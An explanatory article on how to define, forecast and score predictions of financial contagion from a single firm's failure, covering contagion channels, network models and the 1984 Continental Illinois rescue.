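# Forecasting financial contagion from a single firm's failure

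## What counts as contagion, and when is a forecast of it right?

Financial contagion is the spread of distress from one failed firm to others that would otherwise have been in less trouble or none. A firm fails when it can no longer pay what it owes. It then usually files for bankruptcy or, if it is an American bank, passes to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000 and winds up failed banks. The most familiar case is Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, at the start of the worst weeks of a worldwide financial crisis.

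When a large firm is close to failing, officials, economists and investors predict whether the damage will spread. Their predictions are hard to judge right or wrong, because people use "contagion" to mean different things and because governments often intervene before anyone can see what would have happened otherwise.

### Contagion and common shock

Contagion differs from a common shock, which is a loss that hits many firms at once from the same outside cause. If a flood closes a supermarket and the bakery next door, they have suffered a common shock. If the supermarket alone goes bankrupt, and the bakery then closes because it has lost the shoppers the supermarket brought in, that is contagion. The test is whether the bakery would have closed even if the supermarket had stayed open, as it would have in the flood.

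Real cases tend to mix contagion with a shared shock. Suppose a town's main factory has been laying people off, and the supermarket is the first business to fail. Its failure alarms the bank that lent to the whole street, and the bank calls in its loans. The bakery and the bookshop then close. The bakery was already heading for trouble, but the bookshop was not, because it had a steady mail-order trade. Contagion explains the bookshop's closure and the layoffs explain most of the bakery's trouble, though the two closures look alike from outside.

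Helwege (2009), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Systemic Risk*, considers two explanations for the failure of ten banks. If losses passed from bank to bank, an investigator can link one bank's unpaid debts to another's collapse. If all ten bought the same bad assets, no such link exists, even though the banks fail one after another. Helwege still calls this second pattern "information contagion", because the first failure alerts investors to trouble at the others. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, likewise write of "common-shock contagion". With usage that loose, someone who predicted contagion can claim to have been right about almost any cluster of failures. The narrower definition, which counts only the harm that the failure itself added, suits forecasting better.

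Even so, whether an episode looks like indiscriminate contagion or shared exposure can depend on when it is examined. Kaufman and Scott describe a sorting-out period after a big failure, when lenders pull money from every firm that looks similar because they need time to find out which ones are sound. Some of the money later returns to the sound firms. The flight therefore looks indiscriminate in the first week, but after a few months the firms still affected may be mostly those that shared the same bad bets.

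Regulators with confidential data run into this too. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies with about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. That day, several other banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the paperwork for *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) and found that FDIC staff had two possible explanations for the difficulties: heavy demand for withdrawals, or losses on the banks' own securities, which limited their access to other funding.

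### Panic and systemic risk

A run is a rush by lenders or depositors to take their money out before others do. A panic is a general withdrawal of short-term funding from sound and unsound firms alike. Money and Banking's primer *Bank Runs and Panics* defines it as "the plural of a bank run". The slides for *Banking Crises Without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) similarly define panics as sudden episodes in which creditors refuse to renew the short-term debt of a large part of the banking system. The published article (2021), which covers 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, shows that large falls in bank share prices are associated with substantial contractions in credit and output even when no panic occurs. A forecast of a panic is therefore wrong if no panic occurs, even if loans are scarce for the next two years.

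Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops providing credit and payments. Contagion can be much more limited. For example, a carmaker's collapse may bankrupt a parts supplier that sold to nobody else and leave the banks unharmed. Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, divides systemic risk into a triggering event, its spread through the financial sector, and severe damage to the wider economy. He argued that the term remained too vague to guide decisions, and that without an agreed definition, a firm or its creditors can claim "systemic risk" to get public money.

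### Who makes the forecasts

Officials make the most consequential forecasts of contagion, often over a weekend. US law normally requires the FDIC to wind up a failed bank in the cheapest way, which can mean losses for depositors above the insured limit. The Treasury Secretary may waive that rule only after determining that following it would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that the alternative would avoid or reduce them. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must each recommend the waiver by a two-thirds vote. The law in effect requires officials to forecast contagion, but not to give a probability or a date. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of this exception, five in 2008 and 2009 and one in March 2023, for SVB and Signature Bank of New York. GAO found that regulators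 gave six grounds in 2023: withdrawals at other banks, pressure on banks' cash, scarcer credit, businesses unable to reach their money, lost market confidence and harm to the broader economy.

Economists and investors who forecast in public are usually even vaguer. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist, led the winning team in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015), he reports that a panel of readers could take a phrase like "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

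Statistical models give clearer results, but for a somewhat different question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses early warning indicators (EWIs) for banking crises in whole countries rather than for the effects of a particular firm's failure. A typical EWI measures how far lending has grown beyond its usual relation to national income and signals a warning when the gap crosses a threshold.

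Market prices are a kind of forecast. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises as investors grow more worried about that borrower. In March 2023, FDIC and Federal Reserve staff watched these prices for regional banks, along with bank shares.

Some forecasters state a number outright, in tournaments, bets or prediction markets. On 18 May 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would announce bankruptcy before 2027 at 5%, according to Orrery's *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?* (2026). That figure is no guide to what would happen to anyone else after a bankruptcy.

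### Four outcomes

Once a firm has failed without help, a yes-or-no forecast about it can end in one of four ways.

| | The distress spreads | The distress stays contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: it will spread** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Forecast: it will stay contained** | Missed panic | Correct reassurance |

The percentage of forecasts that prove correct is a poor measure of skill, as weather forecasters learned early. In 1884 John Finley, a US sergeant, began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 correct warnings, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. If contagion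 is rare, a forecaster who always predicts containment will also be right most of the time while missing every case of contagion.

The tally also shows why the share of panics caught and the share of warnings that come true should be measured separately. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, about 55%, but only 28 of his 100 warnings came true. *What do EWIs tell us?* (BIS, 2018) makes the same distinction. It sets one of its thresholds to catch at least two thirds of past crises, but as a rule of thumb a crisis follows only about half of the warnings.

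Forecasters can reduce false alarms only by risking more missed crises, and vice versa. For Britain, BIS reports in *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) that a lending threshold of 9 catches both the 1991 and 2007 crises but also produces some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but above 11.5 the indicator misses the 2007 crisis. Nobody knows how policymakers weigh a missed crisis against a false alarm, so BIS has to assume a weighting.

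### What a rescue does to the record

A rescue is any official or officially arranged help that prevents or softens a failure. Suppose officials predict that a bank's collapse will bring down others, the government protects all the bank's depositors, and the other banks survive. The protection may have removed a real danger, which would make the prediction correct, or the other banks might have coped anyway, which would make it a false alarm. The outcome is the same either way, so the forecast can't be tested and the case can't be placed in the table.

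In March 2023, officials protected every deposit at SVB and Signature, and withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and then stabilised. GAO concluded that the guarantee "likely helped prevent further financial instability", but also that no one can know how GAO's indicators would have moved without it. GAO could not separate the guarantee's effect from that of an emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve announced at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the guarantee may have headed off a wider run, or policymakers may have had "itchy trigger fingers" and the other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

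Some forecasts can still be checked after a rescue. The cost of insuring the debt of similar regional banks against default kept climbing until the end of March, so anyone who expected the guarantee to restore confidence at once was wrong. A forecaster can also predict that there will be a general panic by the end of June, which allows for the chance of a rescue and can be checked in July. Officials deciding whether to act need to know whether there will be a panic without a rescue, but a forecast of that can't be checked once a rescue happens.

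Officials tend to rescue the firms whose failure they expect to spread, which skews the evidence on their forecasts. As Helwege observes, no regulator wants to look passive at the start of another depression, so economists seldom see what happens when regulators don't intervene. A forecast of containment is tested when officials let the firm fail, but a forecast of contagion usually leads them to act, so no one learns whether it was correct or a false alarm. An official record with many missed panics and few false alarms therefore does not prove that officials worry too little.

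### Spread to whom, and by when?

"It will spread" could mean that similar firms get into trouble, that the financial system seizes up, or that the whole economy suffers, and any of these can happen without the others. Over the weekend of SVB's failure, before the rescue, the Treasury learned of runs at additional banks, which supported a forecast of trouble at similar banks. Yet conditions across US markets stayed looser than their average since 1971 throughout the episode, according to the Chicago Fed's index of 105 financial measures. The rescue makes it hard to judge what would have happened without it, but someone who had predicted only that the trouble would spread and someone who had predicted that it wouldn't could both have claimed to be right.

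A deadline matters as much. In 2010 a group of economists and investors warned Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, in a letter that the Fed's policy risked currency debasement and inflation. Four years later inflation was still low, and several signers stood by the letter. One, the historian Niall Ferguson, told readers to "note the absence of a date" (Bloomberg, *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right*, 2014). Another, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, called it clever to "never give a number and a date" (reproduced by Equitable Growth in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, 2014). A warning of contagion without a deadline can avoid being proved wrong in the same way.

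The BIS counts a warning as correct if a crisis begins within twelve quarters, and otherwise as a false alarm. This can be harsh, because some signals appear five or six years early and stay on until the crisis breaks out, and the rule treats their early readings as errors. Any window is partly arbitrary, but without one no warning could be called a false alarm, since a crisis might still come later.

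In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) calls the standard the clairvoyance test, which requires that a question have an answer nobody can dispute by a set time. He concedes that the questions that pass tend to be small, while policymakers care about large, blurry ones. He proposes asking a cluster of small questions that together bear on the large one. For a bank failure, these might include whether, within six months, another bank with more than $100 billion in assets fails and whether the Federal Reserve opens a new emergency lending programme.

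In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They agreed that a crash would mean at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at its rival Anthropic, and a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at roughly a quarter, and Marcus put it at about 4%. The bet has a clear scope, deadline and odds, but it does not cover contagion, since all three companies could lose their customers to the same slump without any one of them harming another.

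### Scoring a probability

Forecasts with numbers attached allow a finer measure than the four boxes. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square the difference:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives a panic a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if no panic comes and 0.8² = 0.64 if one does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. In the AI bet, Remmelt's 25% would score about 0.06 without a crash and 0.56 with one, while Marcus's 4% would score 0.002 or 0.92. A vague forecast can't be scored until someone translates it into a probability. If a panic follows a warning of a "distinct possibility", the warning scores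 0.64 if the phrase is read as 20% and 0.04 if it is read as 80%.

Because the score squares the forecast's error, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of a panic is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 5% to sound reassuring can expect about 0.18, and one who exaggerates the risk to 50% can expect 0.25.

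A good average depends on calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In Tetlock's class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a forecaster who gives 60% to every event that happens and 40% to every event that doesn't. Such a forecaster is of little use for telling them apart.

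The Brier score, where lower is better, is harder to interpret when contagion is rare. Suppose one of fifty failures spreads. A forecaster who says 0% every time averages 0.0200, and one who says 2% every time, the true frequency, averages 0.0196. The score therefore barely distinguishes ruling out contagion from perfect calibration. A forecaster who says 2% for the forty-nine failures that don't spread and 60% for the one that does averages 0.0036, but the whole improvement comes from a single forecast, and a lucky guess would have earned the same score.

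## How can one firm's failure bring down others?

A forecaster who wants to improve on the base rate, which is how often past failures have spread, needs some idea of how distress travels between firms. Economists have described five main routes. The failed firm may leave debts unpaid. A hurried sale of its assets may push down prices. Lenders may run on other firms, or they may start to doubt firms that resemble the failed one. The failed firm's suppliers may lose a customer, or its customers may lose a supplier. Most large failures involve several of these routes at once, and the combination may bring down a firm that could survive any one of them.

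### Unpaid debts

Direct exposure is the money one firm stands to lose because the failed firm owes it payment. Suppose firm A fails owing firm B 10 and can repay only 40% of it, so B loses 6. Before the failure, B has assets of 110 (the 10 that A owes it and 100 of securities) and debts of 102. The difference of 8 is B's capital, which absorbs losses before B's own lenders lose anything. A's default reduces B's capital to 2, so B survives. On these figures, the default alone would make B insolvent only if A repaid less than a fifth of the debt.

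The 40% is hard to work out in advance, because what A can repay depends on what other firms repay A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem for a whole group of firms at once. In their model, each firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its owners get nothing. A set of payments that follows these rules for every firm is called a clearing payment vector.

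In a loop of three firms, X owes Y 10, Y owes Z 9 and Z owes X 4. X also has 2 in other assets, Y has 1 and Z has none. If Z pays in full, X has 6 and pays all of it to Y. Y adds its own 1 and pays Z 7 of the 9 it owes. That is enough for Z to pay X the full 4, as assumed, so the payments are consistent. X and Y fail, and Z survives with 3.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that clearing payments always exist and that, under mild conditions, only one set is possible. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as two firms that owe each other 10 and have no other money. They could both pay, by passing the same 10 back and forth, or both default. A later paper with the same title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), ensures that every system has exactly one set of clearing payments by adopting the convention that if no firm has any outside money, nobody pays, because nobody can make the first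 payment.

Other creditors may also be paid before B. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) extended the calculation to banks that must pay depositors, wages and taxes before they repay other banks. These banks can also raise cash by abandoning projects early, but they recover only a fraction of the projects' value.

The timing of repayment matters as well as the amount. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, assume that lenders to a failed bank get nothing back. They argue that just after a default nobody knows how much money will be recovered or when, so the funders of a bank that lent to the failed one are likely to assume the worst. If B's lenders do this, they will count a loss of 10 against capital of 8 and conclude that B has failed too, even if B recovers 4 a year later.

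*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) uses a model of four regions to show how debts can also spread a small local problem through a whole banking system. The share of depositors who need their money early varies by region, so banks hold deposits in other regions. A region with unusually many early withdrawals can then draw on one with few. This works while there is enough cash overall. When total withdrawals exceed total cash, every bank tries to withdraw its deposits from the others before selling its own long-term investments at a loss. These withdrawals cancel out, so the region in trouble gets no help.

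Its banks can still sell some long-term investments early. Allen and Gale call the most that a bank can raise this way without provoking a run its buffer. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, 80 of whom can wait but will stay only if they expect at least 1 each. It holds 60 units of a long-term investment, each of which pays 2 at maturity or fetches 0.5 today. It must keep 40 units to pay the patient depositors, so it can sell 20 and raise 10. Per depositor, the formula is:

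buffer = r × [x − (1 − ω) × c / R]

Here x is the stock of long-term investments, r is the value of one unit today, R is its value at maturity, 1 − ω is the share of depositors who can wait, and c is the payment the bank has promised anyone who withdraws early.

A bank fails when the loss on its deposits elsewhere exceeds its buffer. If each of four regions holds deposits only in the next one round a ring, a single neighbour takes the entire loss from the first failure. If that neighbour fails, its own forced sales add to the damage, so the following region takes a bigger loss, and eventually all four fail. If each region spreads its deposits over the other three, the other three can all survive the same initial shock. If the regions form two separate pairs, failures can't spread beyond the first pair. Low resale prices make contagion more likely because they increase the loss from each failure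 and shrink the buffers meant to absorb it.

Forecasting contagion through this channel requires knowing who lent to the failed firm, how much each lender will recover, how much capital each lender has, and the same facts about the lenders' own lenders. Gai and Kapadia write that even policymakers have little information about these links.

### Fire sales

A fire sale is a forced, hurried sale of assets that pushes down the price of similar assets held by others. It can spread losses between firms that have never dealt with each other. B survived A's default with capital of 2. Suppose A's administrators now sell its securities in a hurry, few buyers turn up, and the price of similar securities falls by 3%. B has sold nothing, but its 100 of securities are now worth 97. The loss of 3 exceeds its capital of 2, so B fails.

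| | Before | After A's default | After the fire sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A's debt to B is worth | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B's securities | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| B's debts | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| **B's capital** | **8** | **2** | **−1** |

B would have survived either loss alone. The price fall by itself would have left it with capital of 5. It would also have survived both losses if A had repaid 60%. B's lenders lose very little at these prices, but B's administrators now have 97 of the same securities to sell, and the sale may cause a firm that had lent nothing to A or B to fail next.

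Gai and Kapadia model the fall in price as q = e^(−αx), where q is the price as a fraction of its old level and x is the share of all such assets that failed banks have put up for sale. They set α to about 1.05, so that selling a tenth of the assets cuts the price by a tenth. A 3% fall requires the sale of just under 3% of the assets. In their simulations, every bank holds 80% of its balance sheet in these assets and has capital equal to 4% of it, so a 5% fall in price would wipe out the capital of every bank at once, including those that had lent nothing to the failed ones.

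In Gai and Kapadia's model, banks start selling assets only after they default. In practice, they point out, prices probably drop sooner, so their estimate is likely to be too low. Borrowing against the assets makes the fall worse, because lenders may seize and sell them once their value drops too far, which lowers the price again. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated form of this spiral in cryptocurrency lending, where software sells a borrower's collateral as soon as its value crosses a set level and nobody can delay the sale to wait for buyers.

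A forecaster of fire sales needs to know who else holds similar assets, how much they have borrowed to buy them, and who has the cash to buy when others must sell. A list of the failed firm's creditors does not provide this information. The effect also depends on whether firms have to record the loss. Gai and Kapadia assume that all banks revalue their assets at the new price. If B could keep valuing its securities at what it paid, its accounts would still show capital of 2, and it might keep operating as long as its lenders did not withdraw their money.

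### Runs

Lenders may withdraw their money even from a healthy bank. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains that banks let depositors withdraw at any time but put the money into investments that they can't sell quickly at a good price. Depositors value the flexibility because they don't know when they will need their money. The arrangement works only if most of them don't withdraw at once.

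*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example with 100 depositors who each put 1 into a bank. Each unit the bank invests is worth 1 if sold after one period and 2 after two. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what remains. Suppose 25 depositors need their money early. Paying them uses up 32 of the 100 units, and the other 68 grow to 136, which gives the 75 who waited about 1.81 each. Because this is more than the 1.28 they would get by withdrawing early, they prefer to wait.

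If each depositor instead expects all the others to withdraw, waiting no longer makes sense. The bank can raise at most 100, and 79 withdrawals at 1.28 would cost more than that, so anyone who waits will get nothing. Everyone rushes to withdraw, and the bank fails. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even though the bank's investments are identical in both cases. In Diamond's example, a depositor who could wait does better to run if he expects more than 56.25% of deposits to be withdrawn early. The bank could rule out runs by paying early leavers only 1, but it would then offer them nothing they couldn't get by holding the investments themselves.

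Almost anything that everyone notices could start a bank run. Diamond and Dybvig include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and a negative government forecast among the possible triggers, so a public prediction of contagion could help to cause it. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might still expect others to act on it. Any company that funds slow projects with very short-term borrowing, not only a bank, can fail in the same way if each lender expects the others to refuse to renew their loans.

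In the model, deposit insurance prevents bank runs because depositors who trust the guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw. In the simplest version, where the bank knows how many people will need their money early, the insurer never has to pay anything.

The theory describes two possible outcomes but does not give the probability of either, which limits its use in forecasting. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) calculated the probability of a run by letting the bank's underlying condition determine which outcome occurs. They drew on theory that the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin helped develop, in which people have slightly different information and must guess what the others will do.

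In a simplified version, a lender who withdraws gets back 1. A lender who stays gets 1.10 if the bank survives and 0.50 if it fails, and the bank survives as long as it can repay everyone who leaves. A lender who is exactly undecided can't tell whether the others have seen slightly better or slightly worse news than she has, so she treats every share of them leaving, from none to all, as equally likely. If the bank has the cash to repay 83% of its lenders, she gives it an 83% chance of surviving. Staying is then worth 0.83 × 1.10 + 0.17 × 0.50, or about 1, the same as leaving.

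The threshold is therefore 83%, so lenders run on a bank that can repay fewer than 83% of them and otherwise stay. A bank that could repay 80% of its lenders would fail in a run, although it would have survived if only half of them had left. If the reward for staying rose from 1.10 to 1.20, the threshold would fall to about 71%. In *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, which builds on Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the threshold depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as the deposit contract.

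One firm's failure can push another across such a threshold without causing it a large loss. If A's default cuts the share of lenders B could repay from 85% to 80%, B fails. Forecasting a run therefore requires knowing precisely how much money lenders can withdraw at short notice, how much cash the firm could raise in that time, and what lenders believe about one another. Only the first two appear in any accounts, and a small error in either can reverse the forecast.

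### Doubt about similar firms

Allen and Gale deliberately left the effects of information out of their model by assuming that everyone knew the true state of the economy. They noted that without this assumption, a crisis in one region could signal trouble in another. The failure then does harm because of what lenders conclude from it, rightly or wrongly.

The size of the effect depends on how lenders explain the failure. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a certain type of bank has a flawed business model. If it does, each such bank has a 50% chance of failing within the year, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Lenders would therefore estimate each bank's risk of failure at about 7%. Then one bank fails for reasons nobody can see. Lenders should now put the probability that the model is flawed at about 74%, and the risk at each of the other banks at about 37%, though none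 of those banks has lost any money. If the first bank failed because its treasurer stole the deposits, lenders would have much less reason to revise their estimates for the others.

A failure everyone expects should therefore do less harm through this channel than one that comes as a shock. Kannan and Koehler-Geib (2009) found some support for this in national crises. They argued that a surprise crisis makes investors doubt their information about other countries too, which raises borrowing costs there and makes another crisis more likely. In data on 38 countries from 1993 to 2005, analysts' growth forecasts for other countries diverged more after the surprise crises in Mexico, Thailand and Russia. The forecasts moved closer together after the crises in Brazil, Turkey and Argentina, which investors had expected. Wider disagreement among forecasts was associated with a higher probability of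 a crisis. However, this evidence comes from only six crises, and countries are very different from firms.

If the other banks do share the flaw, most of what follows is a common shock rather than contagion. To predict the harm to sound banks, a forecaster needs to know which firms lenders regard as similar, how surprised lenders will be, and how quickly a sound firm could prove it is sound.

### Lost suppliers and customers

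A firm may depend on A for its sales even if it lent nothing to A, holds no similar assets and has patient lenders. Suppose a supplier sells 100 of goods a year, 30 of them to A. It spends 60 a year on rent and staff however much it sells, plus 0.30 on materials for each 1 of sales. Before A fails, it makes a profit of 10 a year. Afterwards it sells 70 and spends 81, so it loses 11 a year. With 8 in the bank, it runs out of money in about nine months unless it finds another customer or cuts its costs. This damage builds up slowly, unlike the damage from an unpaid debt or a fall in prices, so a three-month forecast would miss it.

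Suppliers often deliver before they are paid, so their customers owe them money. Allen and Gale mention a model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore in which one firm's shortage of cash spreads down such a chain of credit. A failure can also hurt customers who can't get something that only the failed firm made. Banks are suppliers too, since they supply credit. In Diamond and Dybvig's account, a bank run harms the economy mainly because banks call in loans, which forces borrowers to abandon production. Some of a failed firm's rivals may gain, however, by taking on its customers.

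A forecaster needs to know what share of each supplier's sales goes to the failed firm, how easily customers could buy elsewhere, and whether a new owner would keep the business running through bankruptcy. The last point can matter more than the size of the failed firm's debts, particularly if the firm is a non-bank such as an AI developer.

Acemoglu and colleagues contrast supply links with debts. In their earlier work on production, a lost sale does harm roughly in proportion to its size, and gains in one place offset losses in another. The risk of a large downturn then depends on how uneven the links between industries are, as when a few industries supply nearly all the rest, and not on the number of links. With debts, the number matters very much, because a lender gains nothing extra when its borrower does unusually well and loses nothing when the borrower does somewhat badly, but loses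 a great deal if the borrower defaults.

### Dense networks and sparse ones

If a bank that borrowed small amounts from many other banks fails, each lender loses little. Allen and Gale's model of four regions suggests that more links between banks therefore make a system safer. Other economists have argued that more links give losses more ways to spread. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that more links can have either effect, depending on the size of the initial loss.

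Suppose ten banks can each lose 2 before defaulting, and they owe one another enough for losses to pass through in full. One bank then suffers a large loss. The table shows how many of the other nine fail.

| How the banks lend to one another | Initial loss of 15 | Initial loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each lends equally to all the others | 0 | 9 |
| Each lends only to the next in a ring | 6 | 9 |
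| Two separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each | 4 | 4 |

With a loss of 15, the first bank absorbs 2. In the fully connected system, the other nine share the remaining 13, or about 1.4 each, which they can absorb. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole 13, fails, and passes on 11, and this continues until the remaining loss is small enough for a bank to absorb. With a loss of 25, the other nine banks in the fully connected system would have to cover about 2.6 each, and they all fail. The two separate groups now do best, because losses can't spread beyond the first bank's group and its depositors bear much of the loss.

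The arrangement that was safest becomes as bad as any other when the loss exceeds n × s, where n is the number of banks and s is what each can spare. Here that limit is 10 × 2 = 20. Contagion is more likely when a common shock hits several banks at the same time, because the limit for each loss is then 20 divided by the number of banks hit. Two simultaneous losses of more than 10 each would be enough.

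In a 2008 draft, Gai and Kapadia found a related pattern by simulating 1,000 identical banks, each with a fifth of its assets in loans to other banks. They made one randomly chosen bank fail, as a large fraud might, and tracked the defaults that followed. They did this 1,000 times for each average number of links per bank, and counted a run as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. With an average of three or four links, contagion occurred in about 80% of runs. With more than eight, it occurred in no more than five runs in 1,000, but every bank failed in those runs.

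The reason is how thinly the banks spread their loans. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5% of its assets to each and has capital equal to 4%, so a single default makes it fail. A bank with eight borrowers has lent 2.5% to each, so it can survive one default but not two. Defaults therefore seldom start to spread in a dense network. But once a few banks have failed, many of the survivors have lent to more than one of them.

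Gai and Kapadia call dense financial networks "robust-yet-fragile". Two shocks that look identical beforehand can have very different consequences, depending on where in the network they hit. In the later version of their paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they add that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to how it would cope with the next one. A forecaster therefore can't infer much from a long run of contained failures, because a dense network would produce one whether or not the next failure will spread.

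Both models treat the pattern of lending as fixed once trouble starts, whereas real lenders may cut their losses early or arrange to share them. Gai and Kapadia defend this assumption by arguing that crises move too fast for banks to adjust. Real networks are also less regular than either model's standard case. Aufiero and colleagues describe a few heavily connected banks surrounded by many with few links. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that sparse, uneven networks of this kind are particularly prone to contagion, and that adding links first raises the risk and then lowers it.

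A forecaster who counts only a failed bank's direct creditors can misjudge its importance. Acemoglu and colleagues propose measuring how close every other bank is to it through all direct and indirect chains of debt, with larger debts counting for more. In their model, a large enough loss brings down every bank within a certain distance of the failed one. Calculating that distance requires a nearly complete map of who owes what to whom, and it captures only the contagion that spreads through unpaid debts.

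## What happened when officials predicted that a failure would spread?

In 1984, 1998 and 2008, American officials predicted that a large firm's failure would spread, though they lacked complete information about the debts between firms. Each time a rescue followed, so the forecasts as a whole cannot be tested. But the officials gave reasons for them, and later evidence bears on some of those reasons.

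### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois was a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, one of the ten largest in the United States. Illinois law barred it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers. Instead, it borrowed from other banks, companies and investment funds, mostly abroad and for short periods. Deposit insurance, then limited to $100,000 per depositor, covered only about 15% of its deposits.

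Continental had also bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. The FDIC paid off Penn Square's insured depositors and left the banks that had bought its loans to bear their own losses. In his testimony to Congress, *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank* (1984), FDIC chairman William Isaac recalled hearing beforehand that the damage could spread far beyond Oklahoma City.

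In early May 1984, rumours that Continental was about to fail set off a run. *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* (Carlson and Rose, 2016) shows from the bank's daily records that it lost 30% of its funding in nine days. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about 10% of its deposits in two weeks during one of the worst bank runs of 2008. On 10 May C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervised Continental, publicly denied knowing of any significant change at the bank that would justify the rumours. A week later he wrote to the FDIC that Continental might become unable to pay its debts.

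The rescue began that day, 17 May. The FDIC promised that no depositor or other general creditor would lose money, and together with a group of banks it supplied $2 billion in temporary capital. The Federal Reserve promised to lend whatever cash Continental needed. In July the FDIC agreed to take over $4.5 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion of capital, in return for the right to own 80% of the parent company.

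Officials gave Congress their forecast that autumn, after the rescue. Conover told a House subcommittee in September that without the rescue "we could easily have seen another hundred banking failures". He said there could have been a national or even international crisis, and added, "None of us wanted to find out." Isaac's written testimony in October warned of "catastrophic consequences for other banks and the entire economy". But when members of Congress questioned him, he denied that he or his agency had ever predicted how many banks would fail.

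Conover based his estimate of a hundred bank failures on a count of the banks that had money in Continental. According to the House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank*, a staff report on the rescue, FDIC employees found 2,299 such banks. Sixty-six had more than their entire capital there, and another 113 had between half and all of it. Conover said that the 66 would certainly have failed, and probably "a goodly number" of the 113 as well.

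The FDIC finished that count on 19 June, a month after it had guaranteed Continental's debts. When the subcommittee's chairman, Fernand St Germain, asked what analysis had supported the decision in May, Isaac said he had been given some "very rough" numbers. St Germain asked whether these were educated guesses, and Isaac answered, "That is what this business is, educated guesses."

The count also overstated the danger. As the committee's staff pointed out, it ignored the insured part of each deposit and the money that creditors would have recovered from Continental's assets. Recovery matters a great deal, so the table shows how much a bank would have needed to have in Continental, at different rates of loss, to lose all its capital.

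| Share of the money lost | Deposit that would wipe out a bank's capital | Where the loss rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 times its capital | Implied by Conover's count |
| 50% | 2 times | Illustration |
| 17% | 6 times | Isaac's estimate that small banks would lose over $1 billion of their nearly $6 billion |
| 3.7% | 27 times | The FDIC's eventual loss, spread over $30 billion of uninsured claims |

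The last row uses the FDIC's final loss of about $1.1 billion, which Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* puts at about 3% of the bank's assets. In Carlson and Rose's sample of 109 creditor banks, capital averaged about 6% of assets. At Isaac's loss rate, a typical bank would have failed only if it had more than a third of its assets in Continental. At the FDIC's loss rate, it would have survived even with all its assets there.

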